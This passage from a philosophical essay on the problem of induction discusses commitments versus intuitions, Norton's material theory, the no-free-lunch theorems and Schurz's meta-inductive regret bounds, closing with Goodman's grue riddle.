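Unlike an intuition, a commitment doesn't require a person to consider the claim in question. Most people who count books take for granted that books don't vanish when nobody is watching, though they have never wondered about it. A person can also act on an assumption that seems false, as when Crusoe assumes the fruit is edible though it looks poisonous to him. Wright's trust excludes doubt, but it doesn't require that uniformity *seem* true when we think about it. In Enoch and Schechter's account, the commitment is to a way of forming beliefs, so there needn't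 be any claim that could seem true or false.

People can criticise commitments as well as intuitions. For Wright, we lose our entitlement to a claim when we get sufficient reason to think it false, so we would lose our entitlement to the claim that nature is uniform if its regularities generally broke down. We can also object that a commitment is unnecessary, as Russell could say of the fundamentalist's infallible book. This objection partly answers Salmon's complaint about faith, but it works only against extra commitments, not against someone who replaces induction with something else.

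The two views are also less independent than they look. Philosophers seem to need intuitions to say who is entitled to rely on induction, even if people may not need one to be entitled. Enoch and Schechter test their conditions partly by whether they fit our judgements about which methods are justified, and they would have rejected an account that approved of inferring the third worst explanation. Those judgements already favour induction over counterinduction, and we make them by considering the two methods and finding that only induction seems reasonable.

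## 2001–2026: Local facts and track records in place of a general principle

Philosophers in two other programmes try to avoid relying on judgments about which methods seem reasonable, and give experience a larger role. Those in the first deny that there is a general principle of induction to justify, and argue that each inference is supported by particular facts about its subject matter. Those in the second compare methods of prediction by their track records, and use a mathematical theorem to justify doing so.

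### One presupposition or many?

The idea of local support began with a complaint about Hume's logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosophers Elliott Sober, in 1988, and Samir Okasha, in papers from 2001 to 2005. They accused Hume of a quantifier-shift fallacy. In their view he had shown at most that

- for every inductive inference, there is something about nature that it presupposes,

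but he went on as if he had shown that

- there is something about nature that every inductive inference presupposes.

Similarly, every lock has a key that fits it, but it doesn't follow that one key fits every lock.

Hume's circle arises only if every argument from experience relies on the same principle. But perhaps the expectation that the next loaf will nourish us relies only on some fact about flour and digestion. People could then support this fact with other observations, and that argument would rely on a different fact, say about enzymes, and not on the claim about flour. A sceptic could join all these facts into one very long claim and call that the uniformity principle, but nobody who expects bread to nourish them presupposes the parts about comets or enzymes in distant species.

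The charge seems right about claims concerning nature, but whether it applies to the principle of induction is less clear. The bread eater and the biochemist rely on different facts, yet both treat observed cases as evidence about unobserved ones. On Millican's reading, Hume thought every induction presupposes this. Okasha would deny that the two need to share even a rule, and he offered Bayesian updating as a model of how people could learn from experience without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that everyone who updates this way follows the same rule, Bayes' rule.

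In the doctoral thesis *What a Theory of Induction Could Be*, Strasser (2026) returns to a single general assumption, roughly that the universe is governed by chancy laws that stay the same when shifted in time. Strasser proves that some reasonable inductive inferences follow from it. That would answer the old complaint that any version of the uniformity principle is either too vague to support anything or too specific to be believable. But Strasser concedes that any justification of induction has to assume something, and doesn't offer to prove this assumption to someone who doubts it.

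### Bismuth and wax

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has worked out the local view in most detail. In *The Problem of Induction*, Norton (2021) argues that there are no universal rules of induction, and that every good inductive inference is good because of some fact about its subject. He calls this the material theory of induction.

His standard example compares two inferences:

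- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The inferences about bismuth and wax have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is any good. De Grefte, in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, explains Norton's account of the difference. Bismuth is a chemical element, and elements are generally uniform in their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for many different mixtures, so there is no similar fact about wax. The bismuth inference is still an induction because elements are only generally uniform. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, for example, but diamond is much harder, so a chemist who has tested a few samples of bismuth could still be wrong about the rest.

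The theory gives a good answer to Mill's question of why one case can count for more than thousands. One frozen sample of mercury was enough to generalise from because mercury is an element, while thousands of white swans were not because colour often varies within a species of bird. The theory also explains why we ignore some perfect records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. Nobody takes this as a reason to think they will be under 40 on the next one, because we know that people are a year older at each birthday.

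Defenders of general rules, such as Bayesians, could reply that the facts about elements, birds and birthdays are just more evidence, and that the same rule applies to all of it. Bayesians can reproduce each of Norton's verdicts by choosing suitable prior probabilities. Norton grants that they can, but denies that this justifies their rule. He argues elsewhere that the standard arguments for treating evidential support as probability are all circular.

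### Following the facts back

If there is no universal rule, nobody has to justify one, so Norton concludes that Hume's problem dissolves. But the claim about elements is itself a generalisation that goes well beyond what anyone has observed. The philosophers Peter Achinstein, Thomas Kelly and John Worrall all objected in 2010 that even if local facts support some inductions, they can't support all of them. We can see the difficulty by asking repeatedly what supports the inference about bismuth:

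1. Chemists infer that all bismuth melts at 271°C because elements are generally uniform in their physical properties.
2. They believe this because samples of iron, lead, tin and many other elements have agreed with one another. To extend the pattern to every element, they can rely on the fact that an element's atoms have the same number of electrons, arranged in the same way, and that this arrangement largely fixes its properties.
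3. They believe this because of experiments on particular atoms, mostly in laboratories on Earth. To extend the results to other atoms, they can rely on the fact that the laws governing electrons are the same everywhere.
4. They believe this partly because light from distant stars shows the same patterns of lines as light from hydrogen or iron in the laboratory. But to identify hydrogen in a star by its lines, they have to assume that all hydrogen produces the same lines.

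The last assumption is an instance of the claim about elements, so after four steps we are back where we started. Someone could take a different path at any point, through geology or the design of thermometers, but the number of scientific facts is finite, so every path must eventually return to an earlier fact or stop at one with no further support.

Norton accepts this. He rejects the picture of a chain leading to more and more general claims, and compares science to an arch, in which each stone helps to hold up others. Claims about bismuth support claims about elements, which support claims about bismuth in turn, and the whole structure rests on observation. Scientists can start by adopting a claim provisionally, as builders use scaffolding, but they must later find support for it. Norton points out that science is full of harmless circles. A circle does harm if it leads to a contradiction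 or leaves open what we should conclude, and he thinks scientists get rid of such circles by making ordinary adjustments.

He adds that the regress in Hume's problem is fanciful in a way that his own is not. If someone justifies one rule of induction by a second, and the second by a third, it is hard to imagine what the third would be. A chemist or physicist could really say each of the four steps above.

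This is a more realistic picture of science than a single rule applied over and over. It also improves on Mill's account, in which one wide induction rests on many narrow ones, because Norton can say what makes each narrow one good. But Hume never denied that people reason like this, so the familiarity of the steps doesn't show that they are justified. Even those who agree that Hume's circle is gone disagree about the regress. Sober thought that it still led to a sceptical conclusion, while Okasha wrote that "Perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all".

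### Does the theory depend on externalism?

De Grefte raises a different objection, that Hume's problem is about what people can know or justifiably believe, while Norton's theory is about which claims support which others, whether or not anyone believes them. On this view, Hume showed at most that nobody can establish that inductions are good. They could still be good, and being unable to establish it is a problem only for internalists.

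To apply Norton's theory to beliefs, we have to say when a person who makes a well-supported inference is justified. Suppose a chemist who has never heard of elements melts three samples of bismuth and expects all bismuth to melt at the same temperature. Another chemist does the same with three pieces of wax. They have the same kind of evidence and reason in the same way, so an internalist would have to say that both are justified or that neither is. If one is justified and the other isn't, the difference must lie in facts about bismuth and wax that neither of them knows. De Grefte concludes that Norton's theory entails externalism. But externalist theories, such as reliabilism, can generally dissolve the problem of induction without Norton's theory, so his theory has no special advantage here.

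Norton would not accept this description of his theory. He thinks the problem is about inductive logic, and that attempts to solve it with an externalist theory of belief have failed. He could also say that modern chemists do know about elements, so they have access to the fact that supports their inference. This is a fair reply, but an internalist will ask what entitles chemists to believe the claim about elements, then the claim about electrons, and so on round the arch. Norton can stop this questioning only by saying that the arch as a whole is justified, whether or not anyone can survey it, or that its parts make one another credible, as coherentists think.

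Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, apply the local view to machine learning but claim less for it. They point out that many learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses to choose from. For example, someone predicting harvests from rainfall might choose the set of all straight lines, and the algorithm then finds the line with the smallest errors on past harvests. Mathematicians can prove that, with enough data of a suitable kind, this line will predict nearly as well as the best line, but they can't prove that even the best line will predict well. So the method is justified relative to the model, but choosing the model takes local knowledge about crops.

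On this view, we have good reason to choose the line with the smallest errors over the one with the largest, even though Wolpert's theorems show that no algorithm is best for all possible data. Schurz offers a similar guarantee for induction itself.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Since 2004, Schurz has turned Reichenbach's remark about learning from a clairvoyant's record into a method for combining the predictions of others. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, gives a clear reconstruction. Suppose that several methods predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn. We write 1 for white and 0 for black, and a prediction can be any number in between. In its simplest form, the meta-inductivist's procedure is this:

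1. After each draw, give every method a loss equal to the distance between its prediction and the result. A prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 if the ball is white and 0.8 if it is black.
2. Add up each method's losses so far, and subtract this total from the meta-inductivist's own total. If the answer is negative, replace it with zero. Each method's weight is proportional to the result, so methods that have done no better than the meta-inductivist get no weight.
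3. Predict the weighted average of what the methods predict next.

Suppose there are just two methods. An inductivist has seen many white balls come out of this urn and predicts white every time, while a crystal gazer always predicts black. The meta-inductivist gives them equal weight at the start.

| Draw | Ball | Meta-inductivist's prediction | Inductivist's total loss | Crystal gazer's total loss | Meta-inductivist's total loss |
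|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | white | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | white | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 4 | black | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 5 | white | 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 3.50 |
| 6 | white | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 7 | white | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | white | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3.75 |

Before the sixth draw, for example, the meta-inductivist has lost 1.5 more than the inductivist and 0.5 more than the crystal gazer, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. From the seventh draw on, the meta-inductivist copies the inductivist. If the balls continue to be white, the gap between their total losses stays at 1.75. This averages 0.22 per draw over eight draws, but less than 0.002 per draw over a thousand.

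The meta-inductivist must be able to hedge. Someone who had to say either "white" or "black" each time could be wrong on every draw if the balls came out in the worst possible order. Yet on any sequence of draws, either "always white" or "always black" is right at least half the time. So no method that makes only yes-or-no predictions can be guaranteed to keep up with the best of its rivals. Copying the current leader can also fail badly if the leader keeps changing.

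### The theorem and its bound

Schurz's main result comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. It uses a refined version of the weights, which grow exponentially with each method's past success. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, states it for a pool of m methods after n rounds. If a method's score in each round is 1 minus its loss, then

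(best method's average score) − (meta-inductivist's average score) ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n)

The bound gets closer and closer to zero as n increases, so in the long run the meta-inductivist does at least as well as the best method in the pool. With ten methods and a thousand rounds it is

1.77 × √(2.303 / 1000) = 0.085

If the best of the ten methods had an average score of 0.9, the meta-inductivist's would be at least 0.815. After ten thousand rounds, the gap would be at most 0.027.

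The theorem holds for every possible sequence of events, including chaotic ones and ones an enemy designed to mislead the meta-inductivist. It requires only that the loss of a weighted average of predictions never exceed the same weighted average of their individual losses.

Sterkenburg gives a very short proof of a similar result for a different measure of loss. Suppose ten forecasters each give a probability for the colour of the next ball, and a forecaster's loss on each draw is −ln p, where p is the probability they gave the colour that came up. The meta-inductivist gives each forecaster a prior probability of 1/10 and updates by Bayes' rule. The meta-inductivist's probability for a whole sequence of draws is then the average of the ten forecasters' probabilities for it, so it is at least a tenth of the best forecaster's. Total loss is −ln of the probability given to the whole sequence,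 so the meta-inductivist's total loss never exceeds the best forecaster's by more than ln 10, or about 2.3, however many draws there are.

Schurz's bound improves on Reichenbach's proof because it applies after any number of rounds, not only in the infinite long run. Schurz can also answer the case of a clairvoyant who predicts perfectly where induction fails, because a meta-inductivist who can see the clairvoyant's predictions will soon follow them. He can also give a reason against counterinduction without appealing to its record. Someone who always gave most weight to the methods with the *worst* records might be wrong nearly every time while another method in the pool was right nearly every time. The theorem shows that this can't happen to the meta-inductivist.

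### From meta-induction to induction

None of this yet supports ordinary induction, since the theorem would equally recommend crystal gazing if that had the best record. Schurz therefore adds a second step:

1. Meta-induction is the best way to choose between methods of prediction, and we know this a priori.
2. So far, ordinary induction has been much more successful than any other method people have tried.
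3. So we are justified in continuing to favour ordinary induction.

The second premise is about the past, so even a sceptic can accept it. The argument is the bread eater's, except that a mathematical proof replaces the disputed step from past to future. Sterkenburg judges that it "comes remarkably close" to an actual justification of induction, though he has several objections.

A slightly better record than its rivals isn't enough for induction to determine the meta-inductivist's predictions. Suppose induction has a weight of 10%, and ninety schools of astrology have 1% each. Induction has by far the highest weight, but if all the astrologers predict a black ball, so will the meta-inductivist. Schurz therefore needs to show that induction has been so successful that it now has nearly all the weight. Sterkenburg suggests treating the whole of scientific method as one competitor, against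 horoscopes and the like. Science has plausibly beaten these by a wide margin, though nobody has scored them all on the same predictions.

A second objection is that the theorem recommends meta-induction rather than ordinary induction. If crystal gazing started to predict better than induction tomorrow, the meta-inductivist would gradually switch to it, so the theorem gives us at best a reason to follow induction *for now*. *Crossing Levels* (Henderson 2023) also questions how the justification is supposed to pass from meta-induction to ordinary induction.

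Schurz accepts that the justification depends on present evidence and could be overturned by later evidence, but says this is true of every scientific theory. That seems a good reply, because nobody should want a justification of induction that would survive any amount of failure. But Schurz considers it a more serious problem if meta-induction can recommend only the next prediction, and not a belief about balls in general.

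To deal with this, Schurz (2024) extends the contest to predictions about the distant future and to many series of events. Since nobody can wait that long for results, methods can also "predict" past events that played no part in their design, such as ice ages about 100,000 years apart. Schurz argues that if the successful forecasts in all these contests depend only on how often each kind of event has occurred, and not on the order, then someone who has to act should adopt this pattern in their own degrees of belief. That would commit them to a general view about the future, not just to the next prediction. But these ice ages are all in the past, so Russell would have called them "past futures". Schurz also admits that the method can't justify laws meant to hold forever.

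The third objection is that the theorem guarantees success only in comparison with a fixed, finite pool of methods, although somebody can always propose a new one. Sterkenburg (2019) argued in a follow-up paper that the justification therefore has to work for a growing pool. Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) by extending the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The formula for the bound suggests why the growth rate matters. If the number of methods doubled every round, ln m / n would stay at about 0.69 and the bound at about 1.47, which is useless because the gap can never be more than 1. People don't invent serious methods nearly that fast, so Schurz's extension seems to answer the mathematical part of the objection.

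The philosopher Igor Douven observed that Schurz's theorem doesn't explain why induction has succeeded, and tried to explain it with computer simulations of how methods of learning evolve. Sterkenburg (2021), in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, replied that the simulations take place in an environment that already suits induction. Schurz's argument is unaffected, because it relies only on the fact that induction has succeeded.

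### Today's loaf

A greater difficulty is that the theorem is about averages over many predictions. Someone who follows the meta-inductivist for 999 draws and then predicts the opposite on the thousandth can lower their average score by at most 0.001. They keep almost the same guarantee, so the theorem gives them very little reason not to do this. But the bread eater wants to know what to expect from one particular loaf, and a single mistake about a poisonous one could kill them.

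Sterkenburg considers the related problem that infinitely many methods do equally well in the long run. He answers that we can look for the method whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. This would fix every prediction, as he says, but we need a reason to care most about the worst case. Someone who thought nature was probably regular would prefer a method that does better in regular worlds, even if it might do worse in others. Sterkenburg's reason is that any other standard would treat some courses of events as more likely or more important, and so bring back an assumption about nature. That is a good reason for someone who wants to assume nothing, but it doesn't show that the resulting predictions are likely to be true.

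Schurz agrees that the best available method may not be reliable. In a chaotic world it may be hardly better than guessing, and its predictions may not be worth believing. To get from the method to a belief, Schurz relies on what he calls the optimality principle. If people have to act as though they had some degrees of belief, and meta-induction recommends certain ones as the best available, it is rational to adopt those. Schurz calls the idea behind this principle an *a priori* requirement of coherence between what people believe and how they act. The requirement is reasonable, but it is a claim about rationality that goes beyond the theorem, and Carnap would have counted our acceptance of such a claim as intuition.

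### Goodman's riddle for both programmes

Suppose one method in Schurz's pool has always predicted that the next emerald will be green, and another has always predicted that it will be grue. Until 2030 they make the same predictions, so they have the same losses and get the same weight. For the first new emerald of 2030, one predicts green and the other blue, and a meta-inductivist with only these two methods would give each colour a probability of one half.

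Schurz originally set the problem aside by allowing only methods that use ordinary properties like green. Sterkenburg calls this "a weak response" because Goodman had already rejected it when Carnap proposed it. Treating science as a single competitor doesn't help, since "science until 2030 and the reverse afterwards" has exactly the same record as science. In 2024 Schurz discussed methods that copy a successful one except in cases nobody has tested. He thought that as the tests multiplied, these copies would become so complicated and arbitrary that including them would be unreasonable. Yet the method that switches in 2030 needs only one extra clause, however many emeralds people examine before then. If we leave it out or give it a low initial weight, we judge it a worse guide before any observation has counted against it.

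Norton's theory avoids the riddle at first. Emeralds owe their green to traces of metal in the crystal, and nothing we know about crystals makes the year 2030 important. But we can replace each fact in Norton's arch with one that agrees with it until 2030 and differs afterwards. In this rival science, elements are uniform in their grue-like properties, the laws governing electrons change on the same date, and the claims support one another as well as ours do. It is consistent and rests on the same observations. Norton thinks scientists would settle such a conflict by investigating further, but no investigation before 2030 could settle it.

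Once a few emeralds observed in 2030 had turned out to be green or blue, the meta-inductivist would drop whichever method had predicted wrongly, and scientists would give up one of the two arches. Anyone who expects the first of those emeralds to be green before seeing it needs a reason that neither the theorem nor the arch provides.
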